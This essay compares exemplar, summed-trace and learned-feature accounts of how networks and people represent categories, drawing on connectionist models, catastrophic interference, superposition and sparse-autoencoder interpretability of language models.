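| five, two letters changed, shown three times each | people | not tested | 0.19 | 0.23* | 0.15 |
| | network | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29* | 0.15 |
| fifteen, two letters changed, shown once each | people | not tested | 0.16 | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| | network | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18* | 0.09 |
| five, one letter changed | network | 0.28 | 0.24* | 0.12 | not tested |

The figures for people are increases in the probability of identifying a letter, while those for the network are changes in the strength of its response, so only the order within each row can be compared. Wherever Whittlesea found a difference within an experiment, the network produced one in the same direction. When people had studied fifteen strings, the increase was slightly larger for strings one letter from the prototype than for the studied strings, but the difference is too small to appear at two decimal places.

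Using the same learning rule, the network sometimes responds most strongly to the prototype and sometimes to a studied string, depending on how many strings it was trained on and how much they differ. This is good evidence that memory for particular items does not require separate records. It is weaker evidence about people, because McClelland and Rumelhart chose how to encode the letters, and they acknowledge that the amount of overlap in the encoding affects whether the network responds more strongly to the prototype or to the instances.

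### The functional equivalent of a prototype

McClelland and Rumelhart claim that summed traces can provide the "functional equivalent" of a prototype. They mean that the network behaves as though it had learned a prototype, to the extent that a prototype describes its training patterns well. It can complete the central pattern from a part, respond strongly to it, and retrieve it from the class name.

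The network does not necessarily keep a prototype in a separate place or form one for every class. Nor has it necessarily worked out which properties dogs share and represented each separately. The modellers supplied the dimensions, here the 16 visual units, as in the exemplar models. McClelland and Rumelhart say that models still need to find their own ways of turning stimuli into patterns of activation.

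They make the same claim about the logogen, a hypothetical detector that responds whenever a particular word appears. After training on distortions of eight patterns, their network responded most strongly to a pattern it had just been shown again, somewhat less strongly to a new distortion of that pattern, and least strongly to a pattern it had not been shown again. People likewise recognise a word more easily after recently seeing or hearing it, and the benefit usually shrinks if the word changes from print to speech or from one voice to another. A single detector for all uses of the word does not readily explain why these changes matter.

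McClelland and Rumelhart admit that exemplar models would make the same predictions in most of these simulations. They complain that exemplar theorists assume separate storage without providing evidence for it. The complaint is fair, but simulations for which both kinds of model make the same predictions are not evidence for shared storage either.

A later exchange between philosophers helps distinguish adding traces together from representing features. In *On the spuriousness of the symbolic/subsymbolic distinction*, Marinov (1993) disputed that connectionist models (networks of simple units like these) differ fundamentally from programs that manipulate symbols. In a reply, *Superpositional connectionism*, Clark (1993) agreed that networks are not distinctive in dividing a concept into microfeatures, the small properties that make it up. Symbolic programs can do this too, and some, such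 as ID3, also learn from statistics. Clark argued that connectionism is distinctive because a network creates many distributed representations and stores them on top of one another.

Clark's position implies that a system could represent something by its microfeatures without superposing its memories. Clark also thought the effects of superposition would be easier to see during learning, or when a trained system learned something new, than in how it solved its original task.

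In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) objected that Clark never defines "representation". If a network improves gradually, it is unclear when it begins to represent a pattern, or what would count as misrepresenting one. The objection is stronger against any claim that the prototype is literally in the weights than against McClelland and Rumelhart's claim of functional equivalence, which researchers can test by presenting part of a pattern and checking what the network returns.

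### Patterns that the weights cannot hold

The delta rule finds suitable weights only if they exist. McClelland and Rumelhart state this condition as a linear predictability constraint. The external input to each unit must equal a weighted sum of the other units' activations, with the same weights for every pattern.

The five instances break this rule. In instance 1, unit 1 should be −1 while the other four units are +1, so the total of the four weights into unit 1 must be negative. In instance 2, unit 1 should be +1 while unit 2 is −1, so the total minus twice the weight from unit 2 must be positive. Instances 3, 4 and 5 impose the same condition on the other three weights. Adding these four conditions gives four times the total minus twice the total, which is twice the total, so the total must be positive. It can't be both negative and positive, so no learning rule could make this network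 retain all five instances.

Giving each instance its own name unit, set to +1 for that instance and −1 for the others, would solve the problem. Unit 1 would then always have the opposite value to the first name unit, so a single weight of −1 would predict it. What the network can store therefore depends on the encoding of the instances as well as their number.

Experiments on people raise a similar difficulty. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) found that people could learn classes that no weighted sum of separate dimensions can tell apart, and sometimes learned them more easily than classes that such a sum can separate. For example, no such sum can separate a class of large red and small blue cards from small red and large blue ones, because neither colour nor size predicts membership on its own.

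McClelland and Rumelhart reply that the network needs a context-sensitive encoding, in which the pattern for one property depends on the others, so red on a large card has a different pattern from red on a small one. They admit that choosing such an encoding is rather ad hoc, because there are many possibilities and no principle for selecting among them. At the extreme, a modeller could give every combination of properties its own unit, but that would come close to storing the instances separately.

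Networks with hidden layers can learn useful combinations of inputs. *Perspectives in Memory Research* notes that memories based on simple tables of weights cannot make decisions that depend on several inputs together, and that newer learning methods overcome some of these limits but need many training examples. One such method is backpropagation, which extends error correction to hidden units. Stich describes a network of this newer kind that Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. The network's internal representation of a word includes its context, so every occurrence of the word has its own representation.

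### When new learning erases the old

When a network learns by correcting errors, each weight change reduces the error on the current pattern but may worsen the response to an earlier one. A network that only adds outer products does not have this problem, because the order of the instances makes no difference to the sum.

A single output unit with three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose pattern a, (+1, +1, +1), should produce +1, and pattern b, (+1, +1, −1), should produce −1. The weights start at zero, and each presentation of a pattern completely corrects the error for that pattern.

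| presentations so far | weights | response to a | response to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| a, b | −0.11, −0.11, 0.78 | 0.56 | −1 |
| a, b, a | 0.04, 0.04, 0.93 | 1 | −0.85 |
| many alternations | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

Learning pattern b damages the network's response to pattern a, because the two patterns share weights. If training keeps alternating between them, the network settles on weights that work for both, and comes to rely entirely on the input that distinguishes them.

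McCloskey and Cohen (1989) showed that the damage can be severe in a network trained by backpropagation. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), they first taught a network 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was 0%. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

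They also compared a network with people who had learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cue words with new words. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once they had learned the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

A network may retain more than such tests suggest. According to French, Hetherington and Seidenberg often found that a network could very quickly relearn items it seemed to have forgotten, so its weights must have kept some trace of them. Later work showed that this was not always so.

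Most early remedies made the patterns overlap less, for example by allowing only a few hidden units to be active at once. French counts ALCOVE among the networks that benefit from small overlap, since each of its hidden units responds only to inputs near its own position. But French also reports that sparse patterns led to poorer generalization to new instances. This is to be expected, because a network can apply what it learned about one dog to another only if the two patterns share weights.

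Earlier learning can also protect a network from catastrophic interference. McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain. The network had probably already learned the domain's regularities from the sample, so new instances required only small changes to its weights. Lists of arbitrary word pairs have no such regularities, so experiments that use them may exaggerate how hard it is to learn a new member of a familiar class.

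### A fast store beside a slow one

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly accepted the problem and argued that the brain solves it with two memory systems. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores new experiences quickly without disturbing what the neocortex already contains. It later reinstates them in the neocortex repeatedly, interspersed with other experiences.

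Their main demonstration used a network, originally designed by Rumelhart, that learned facts about plants and animals. Given "robin" and "can", it had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly". McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, describes how Rumelhart tested the network on a new bird by teaching it only that a sparrow was a bird, an animal and a living thing. The network then responded that a sparrow could fly, was small and had wings, but gave no clear answer about its colour or whether it could sing. The birds it had already learned about differed on these two points.

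McClelland and colleagues then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented these facts repeatedly on their own, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the earlier ones, learning took much longer and caused very little interference.

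Slow learning also gives a better estimate of what holds for the class. Suppose each new instance moves a weight a fraction ε of the way towards the value that instance alone would suggest. If ε is 0.5, the latest instance determines half of the weight, so the weight changes sharply with every new dog. If ε is 0.01, the latest instance determines only 1%, and the weight stays close to an average over hundreds of instances. The small changes needed to find what many events have in common are too small for learning a single event at once.

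Studies of people with damage to the hippocampus provide some support for this division. These people have great difficulty learning arbitrary pairs of words. But in studies by Knowlton and Squire, they were as good as other people at judging whether new items came from the same prototype as the items they had studied. We would expect this if knowledge of what a class has in common could accumulate without the fast store. The result is not decisive, because sorting items into classes may require less precise memories than recalling a particular pair.

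The timing of memory loss is harder to explain with a single memory system. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories from the preceding months or years but keep older ones. In three animal experiments, animals that had surgery soon after learning remembered less than those that had it later. If the memories had only decayed, the longer delay should have made performance worse. The results suggest that something outside the hippocampus had gradually taken over the memories.

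This account keeps the slow, overlapping memory but gives up the idea that it is the learner's only memory. McClelland agrees with McCloskey and Cohen that networks trained by backpropagation are poor models of memory for single events. On this view, added traces explain how a learner learns what dogs are generally like, but the learner needs another kind of storage to remember a dog it met once this morning.

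## The view that networks learn features that members share

A network that detects fur, floppy ears and snouts separately can respond correctly to a new dog because the dog has all three. On the feature view, the network represents a class as a pattern of properties like these, most of which also occur in other classes. The network needs to learn each property only once, and what it learns about fur from cats will help it recognize dogs.

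In the exemplar models and the added-trace memories, a modeller chose the properties in advance. In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can find useful properties themselves, which lets the feature view explain much more.

### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) invented two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", a network had to activate the output units for the right people, here Colin's two aunts. The two trees contained 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them by backpropagation.

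Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made no pair of people more alike than any other pair. The 24 input units for people fed into six hidden units. After training, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians, while most of the others ignored nationality. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared explicitly in the facts.

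None of the six units encoded the first person's sex. Hinton explains this by arguing that it adds nothing, since the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). The features a network learns therefore depend on its task as well as on how the instances vary.

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It answered all four remaining questions correctly the first time and three the second. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) also reports four out of four.

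The test had only four questions, but a memory that just linked inputs directly to outputs would have done badly on it. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one, so direct associations would have favored wrong answers. The network had to use what that person shared with others. Hinton describes units that make "micro-inferences", for example that if the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, the second person is old too. One such unit can apply to many facts. The network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, an error we would expect if the two families shared features.

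### Broad classes before narrow ones

Rumelhart's network of living things, which McClelland and colleagues used for the penguin experiment, also starts with one input unit per item, so before training a robin is no more like a canary than like a rose. Rogers and McClelland (2007), in a précis of their book *Semantic Cognition*, trained a version on eight plants and animals and recorded its hidden activations during training. After 50 passes through the facts, all eight patterns were nearly the same. After 100, plants differed from animals, but the oak's pattern was still closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By 150, trees differed from flowers.

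Children seem to follow a similar order. When experimenters control for how alike things look, infants distinguish animals from furniture at about seven to nine months, and fish from birds only later.

Rogers and McClelland use the way weight changes add up to explain why a network learns widely shared properties before specific ones. When the network learns that a canary can move, the weight change also suits the other animals, so such changes accumulate. When it learns that a canary can sing, the change is wrong for most other animals, and learning about them reverses it. The deviations of individual instances cancel in much the same way when a memory adds traces together.

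Hidden layers add a second effect, because error signals travel back most strongly through weights that are already useful. Once the network has begun to separate animals from plants, learning that a canary can move changes the canary's hidden pattern more than learning that it can sing.

Rogers and McClelland say that their hidden units do not correspond to semantic features. To find out what the network has learned about canaries, a researcher has to give it an input and look at the output. The patterns of activity across the hidden units do capture which items are similar, so one could also describe the network as learning the similarity function that exemplar models assume.

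### Learning one distinction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why broad distinctions come first. They studied a network with one hidden layer in which every unit simply passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network can compute nothing that a single table of weights could not, but it learns differently. One of their examples has four items and seven properties:

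| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits any such table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength s, called its singular value. Multiplying each mode by its strength and adding the results gives back the original table.

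During training, the strength a of each mode in the network follows the equation

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the pace of learning. The factor (s − a) is the remaining error, as in the delta rule. The factor a appears because the signal passes through two sets of weights, and each set can learn only as fast as the other lets the signal through. A mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. The equation assumes small learning steps, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs.

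The strengths follow from how many properties the items share. Each item has three properties, of which it shares two with the other item in its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. For the animal–plant mode, this gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4 − 1 = 3, and s is the square root of 3. If every mode starts at 0.001 and τ is 1, the modes develop as follows:

| mode | canary | salmon | oak | rose | strength s | time to reach half of s |
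|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| animals or plants | + | + | − | − | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| canary or salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.45 |
| oak or rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 3.45 |

In a network without a hidden layer, the factor 2a disappears. If all the modes start near zero, each reaches half its strength at a time of about 0.69, so the network doesn't learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

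The theory also predicts temporary false beliefs. At full strength, the first two modes each add 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon flies, and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5. The canary–salmon mode develops last, so the prediction rises to about 0.38 before falling to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from experience.

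The network does not need anyone to mark out the classes. Suppose that each of a class's properties occurs in its members with probability p, and that properties otherwise occur with probability q. If the class has K items and L properties, out of N items and M properties overall, its coherence is

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KL / √(NM).

The network learns the class only if its coherence, C, is greater than 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a class of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 when the first fraction equals 1, so the network can learn it.

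In this theory, a mode's pattern over properties is also a kind of prototype. It is a weighted average of all the items, in which the most typical items count most. An item's typicality depends on how much its properties overlap with that pattern.

### A feature learned or a feature found?

Each of the five instances differs from their prototype on one unit. Adding their traces together gives the memory's self-connections a weight of 5 and all its other connections a weight of 1. If the memory keeps its self-connections, its response to the prototype is nine times the prototype.

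An eigenvector of a table of weights is a direction that the table stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is stretched or shrunk. The prototype is thus an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. The table multiplies any pattern whose values add up to zero, such as (+1, −1, 0, 0, 0), by 4. There are four perpendicular directions of this kind, and the instances differ along them. For example, instance 2 minus instance 1 is (+2, −2, 0, 0, 0).

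Adding the traces was therefore enough to make the prototype the strongest direction in the weights. A two-layer linear network that learned to produce each instance from its own input unit would have modes with strengths 3 and 2, the square roots of 9 and 4. It would learn the prototype's direction first, and for a while its output would be close to 0.6 on every unit for all five instances.

It is unclear whether either network learned a feature or the analyst found one. Even a table of random numbers has singular modes, so their existence is weak evidence of a learned feature. The analyst also has some choice over which modes to use. Any four perpendicular directions whose values add up to zero would describe the differences between the instances equally well. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes could likewise be replaced by mixtures of the two, because they have equal strengths.

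The two-layer network learns the modes at different times, which is some evidence for this view. But Saxe and colleagues show that its hidden patterns can be rotated without changing its output, so no single unit has to stand for a mode. Two networks they trained in the same environment had different hidden units, but the similarities between items were nearly identical in both.

To show that a network represents a feature separately, researchers need to show that later layers use it separately. Changing the activations along one direction and observing a matching change in the output is not quite enough. The summed memory would pass that test, because strengthening the prototype or any other eigenvector in its input strengthens only that eigenvector in its output. Better evidence would be a later unit that responds to the class direction and ignores the differences between instances. Researchers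 could also remove the direction and see whether the network fails on new dogs but still recognises familiar ones. The direction should also have the same effect in inputs unlike those in which the researchers found it.

### More features than dimensions

Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues divide into two claims: we can break a network's activations down into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature corresponds to a direction. In a famous but disputed example, starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

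Representing features as directions is useful in a network because a unit that computes a weighted sum can detect a direction in a single step. Whatever a later layer learns about that direction then applies to every input that contains it, even if the input as a whole resembles no training example. An exemplar model cannot generalize that far if the influence of each stored example fades with overall distance.

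Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to find out whether a network could keep more features than it has dimensions. Its input x lists the strengths of n features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m hidden activations and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains an adjustable constant for each feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to important features. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds more error through interference than it removes, so the model keeps only the m most important features.

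A model with two features and one hidden unit shows what the ReLU changes. The features have weights +1 and −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.7, h is 0.7 and the model computes (0.7, −0.7), which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, (0.7, 0). If both are present at 0.7, they cancel and the model recovers neither. The arrangement is therefore useful when the two features rarely occur together.

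With five features and two hidden units, the model kept two features in perpendicular directions when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a single active feature adds 0.31 to the outputs for its two neighbours and −0.81 to the outputs for the other two. A negative bias can largely filter out the positive values, and the ReLU removes the negative ones.

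In these experiments, the researchers supplied the features, which occurred independently of one another. The results show how a network can store features it is given, but not how it would learn that a feature such as floppy ears is useful to detect.

The toy model's weights also resemble a memory made of added traces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats these weights as a sum of simple tables, one for each feature, and the model needs only the tables for the features present in its input. A memory that adds outer products is also a sum of simple tables, but with one table per instance.

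Later work distinguishes degrees of feature superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes partial superposition, in which a model's directions overlap but some features remain unrepresented, and full superposition, in which the model represents them all. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that four families of open language models were in the strong regime, where a model represents nearly all features with overlapping directions. In the models' output layers, the average squared overlap between directions was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

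However, random directions would overlap by the same amount, and each direction that Liu and colleagues measured stands for a word or part of a word. Their result is good evidence that language models pack many directions into few dimensions, but it does not show whether any of those directions represents a property shared by a class.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

In a language model, nobody has a list of the features to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to produce such a list. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

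f = ReLU(Eh + c)

h′ = Df + d.

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are constants. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature. In a common version, training reduces the squared difference between h and h′ plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation vector with little total feature strength. Other versions keep only the few largest strengths.

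The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the hidden activations are (0.31, 0.95), which is the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder could reconstruct them from feature 2 at strength 1, or from the neighbouring features 1 and 3, each at strength 1.62. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty favours the single feature.

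Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Case Study*, an online assessment of these features, makes clear that saying the model itself uses them as units of computation is a further claim. Reconstruction cannot establish this, because the autoencoder is trained to find a compact description whether or not later layers use its parts.

### Changing a feature to see what it does

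Recent studies test this claim by intervening on the features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped features that became active together on a few prompts. Some groups represented particular countries or words, and others represented relations, such as a country's capital. Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one made the model answer as if the prompt had been different. When they changed a concept and a relation together, the answers reflected both changes.

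These results are good evidence that networks learn reusable parts. A relation such as "capital of" applies to a whole class of countries, and a network that stored each country–capital pair separately would have no obvious component for the relation alone. But the researchers intervened on groups of features, so the results are stronger evidence that the relation has a separable component than that this component is a single direction.

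Interventions across languages are another demanding test, because languages express the same meaning in very different words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but also describe how features in one layer affect later layers. It found that languages converge on a shared space in a model's middle layers, even when English dominated the training text.

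A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, describes interventions on such shared features. The researchers could replace the operation "antonym" with "synonym", change the word it applied to, or change the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed about four times the usual activation, with similar figures across languages. That consistency suggests the researchers were changing the same feature each time, though activations this strong may not show how the model normally uses it.

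Researchers have also applied the method to grammar and to images. *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features* (2025) looks for features at six levels of language, from speech sounds to the use of language in context, and checks its interpretations by intervening on the features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* describes a test in which researchers give a model an empty image, activate one feature in the part that processes images, and ask the model what it sees. The answer can reveal the visual concept that the feature represents. Because the image is empty, an answer of "a dog" would have to come from the feature and from what later layers have learned to do with it.

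These successes do not extend to every feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that some features with clear descriptions have weak or unexpected effects. A preliminary post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could check whether a model uses a feature separately by examining those connections directly, as well as the inputs that activate the feature.

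## Which classes resist description by features

A network can recognise dogs by their shared features only if dogs have features in common. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that things we call by the same name need not have anything in common. They may instead be connected by overlapping similarities, like members of a family.

### Members with nothing in common

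*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) describes a class with four members, AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter is a property. Every member shares a property with at least one other, but no property occurs in all four.

In one study, 400 students listed the attributes of 20 members of each of six broad classes: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In four of the classes, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Even an attribute that all the members shared could do little to distinguish a class. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread.

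People often feel sure that such classes do have common features, even when they cannot name one. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people may think of the best examples when they hear the word "vehicle", and assume that all vehicles share those examples' common features. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two.

Rosch and Mervis also gave each member a family resemblance score. An attribute is worth one point for every member that has it, and a member's score is the sum of its attributes' points. In the lettered class, A and E are worth 1 point each and the other letters 2, so AB and DE score 3, while BC and CD score 4. In the six real classes, the rank correlation between these scores and people's ratings of each member's typicality ranged from 0.84 to 0.94.

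The feature view can accommodate these classes if it does not require a single feature common to all members. A unit that counts how many of the five properties are present and responds to two or more will accept all four members. But it will also accept AC and BD, and changing the weights cannot exclude both without also excluding AB or CD. AB and CD together contain the same four properties as AC and BD, so the two pairs have the same combined total. If AB and CD are both above the threshold, AC and BD cannot both be below it.

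The high correlations do not favour features over the other views either. A member's score is the total of the attributes it shares with each member of the class, including itself. An exemplar model that added up these overlaps would give the same score, and so would a memory that added the traces together. Rosch and Mervis present family resemblance as a description of classes, not a model of how people process them.

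The lack of a common feature is mainly a problem for broad classes such as furniture. When students listed attributes for pictures of six narrower kinds of object, including cars and chairs, many more attributes were true of every picture in a class than for the broad classes.

### Classes that depend on a combination

A weighted sum can tolerate a missing feature, such as a dog's missing leg. It fails when a feature counts for membership in one context and against it in another. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied this with eight stimuli that varied in shape, colour and size. There are only six basic ways to divide such a set into two classes of four. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the study with 120 students, 40 for each problem, using solid or dotted lines in place of colour. The table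 translates the problems back into colours:

| type | one of the two classes | can a weighted sum separate the classes? | average trials to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | squares | yes | 44 |
| II | black squares and white triangles | no | 85 |
| III | large squares and small black shapes | no | 122 |
| IV | at least two of: square, black, large | yes | 127 |
| V | squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | no | 134 |
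| VI | an odd number of: square, black, large | no | more than 190 |

Type II is the exclusive-or problem. Let c be the weight for black and s the weight for square, with white and triangle adding nothing. The weighted sums are then:

| card | class | weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| black square | one | c + s |
| white triangle | one | 0 |
| black triangle | two | c |
| white square | two | s |

The two sums for class one add up to c + s, and so do the two sums for class two. If a threshold t separated the classes, one pair would have to add up to more than 2t and the other to less, which is impossible for any choice of weights because the two totals are equal.

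People nevertheless learned Type II faster than Type IV, a small family resemblance class that a weighted sum can solve. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore size in Type II, whereas Types III to V require attention to all three properties. Without such a shift in attention, models based on similarity tend to predict the opposite order. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to the learning data, and the best overall was ALCOVE, the exemplar network that learns how much attention to give each dimension. The order also depends on the materials. When people could not easily attend to the dimensions separately, they found Type II harder than Types III to V.

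Exclusive-or classes are hard to learn in absolute terms. In *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011) found that both monkeys and humans had substantial difficulty with them and kept making errors.

The feature view has a simple remedy, which is to add a feature. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, point out that a third input solves the problem if it is 1 whenever the first two inputs match. A network with a hidden layer can also build what it needs. If b is 1 for black and q is 1 for square, two hidden units are enough:

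h₁ = ReLU(b − q)

h₂ = ReLU(q − b).

The first unit, h₁, is active only for the black triangle and the second only for the white square, so their sum is 1 for class two and 0 for class one. With just four cards, each unit could equally well be a record of one instance. The units begin to act as features when the cards also vary in size, because h₁ then responds to both large and small black triangles. Whatever the network learns about the large one also applies to the small one.

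That advantage disappears if every combination of shape, colour and size has its own unit. Each of the eight units is then active for exactly one card, so the network is an exemplar store without a similarity function. It can learn any division of the cards, but it has no basis for classifying a card left out of training, because that card's unit never acquires a weight. With 20 two-valued properties, the network would need more than a million such units.

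One could instead solve Type VI with a single feature, "has an odd number of these properties". But for any class, one can define a feature that all the members have and nothing else has. If such features are allowed, the feature view explains nothing, because the feature only restates the class. To make the view testable, its defenders need to show that the feature has other uses, as fur does for recognising both dogs and cats.

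### Where do new features come from?

The remedy also assumes that a learner can acquire the missing feature. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the most basic features cannot be learned. Suppose an experimenter shows someone a series of cards and says which are "flurgs". The person guesses that flurgs are green triangles and checks the guess against the next card. As Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) describe the argument, all concept learning must work this way, by forming and testing hypotheses, and nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it.

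Someone who can think of green things and of triangles can therefore learn what a flurg is. But if being a flurg is not a combination of simpler properties, the only correct hypothesis is that flurgs are flurgs, and a person must already have the concept to state it. Fodor concluded that primitive concepts are innate. He also thought that most everyday concepts are primitive, so he held that nearly every concept with its own word is innate.

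Few people accept Fodor's nativism about concepts, but Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, say its mistake has been hard to pinpoint. They complain that earlier replies stay too close to Fodor's framing of the problem and fail to explain how anyone acquires a new primitive concept.

Neural networks cast doubt on the premise that learning means testing hypotheses. Hinton's family-tree network learned through small changes to its weights, with no stated hypothesis about nationality, yet it ended up with a unit that distinguished English people from Italians. The network's architecture had settled in advance which features it could ever represent, as Fodor's defenders could point out, but a computer that can run any program does not already contain every program. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science and information theory to argue that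 Fodor is wrong about expressive power, the structure of concepts and what it takes to possess one. It concludes that, in an important sense, people do learn new concepts.

Drawing on experiments, Schyns and colleagues make the related argument that people create features when they need them to tell classes apart. In a study by Schyns and Rodet, people learned three classes of "Martian cells". A blob x marked the first class, a blob y marked the second, and x and y side by side marked the third. One group learned the two single-blob classes first, and another learned the double-blob class first.

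Everyone could sort all three kinds of cell afterwards, so they could all see both blobs. Schyns and Rodet then showed them cells in which x and y were separated. People who had learned the single blobs first put these cells in the double-blob class. The others put them in one of the single-blob classes, apparently because they had learned the pair as one shape, which was now missing.

The experiment is good evidence that the order of learning affects how people divide up an object, but weaker evidence that they created a feature from nothing. Schyns and colleagues admit that people behave the same way whether a feature does not yet exist or exists but gets no attention. They also accept that any new visual feature can be reduced to the pattern of light on the retina. In their commentary *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) question what it could mean for a new feature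 not to be derivable from the features a learner already has.

Schyns and colleagues reply that a learner may be unable to find a feature in practice even if it is derivable in principle. If a learner divides each dimension into ten steps, two dimensions give 100 cells to explore and four give 10,000. An image has thousands of pixels, each a dimension, so an unguided learner starting from raw pixels might need an impossible number of examples to find the feature "has feathers".

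None of this gives exemplar models or added-trace memories an advantage, because both also depend on an encoding that they do not explain.

### When the tool changes the features

Much of the evidence from trained networks comes from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a long list of candidate features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for features such as "begins with L" in Gemma Scope, a collection of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma language models.

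A single feature in a small autoencoder may split into two or more in a larger one. One study measured this by predicting a word's first letter from one of the autoencoder's features, then from two, and so on. For L, two features did much better than one, so the autoencoder had split the property of starting with L. For N, a second feature made little difference. Splitting was more common in autoencoders that allowed fewer features to be active at once.

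In absorption, a general feature stays inactive for some of the words it should cover, because a more specific feature represents the general property too. The penalty on total feature strength can cause this. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions, and the word "lion" has both at strength 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations perfectly with two features, at a total strength of 2, or with one feature that points halfway between them, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty. The "begins with L" feature then stays inactive for "lion" but still responds to "lemon" and "lake".

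*A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. A researcher who enlarges the dictionary to find finer features may therefore get general features with arbitrary exceptions, plus features for single words. This resembles the shift from combinations to exemplars, but it may happen only in the autoencoder. In the lion example, the model has a general direction for L, but the autoencoder's L feature does not activate on "lion". Defenders of the feature view can fairly call this a fault of the autoencoder.

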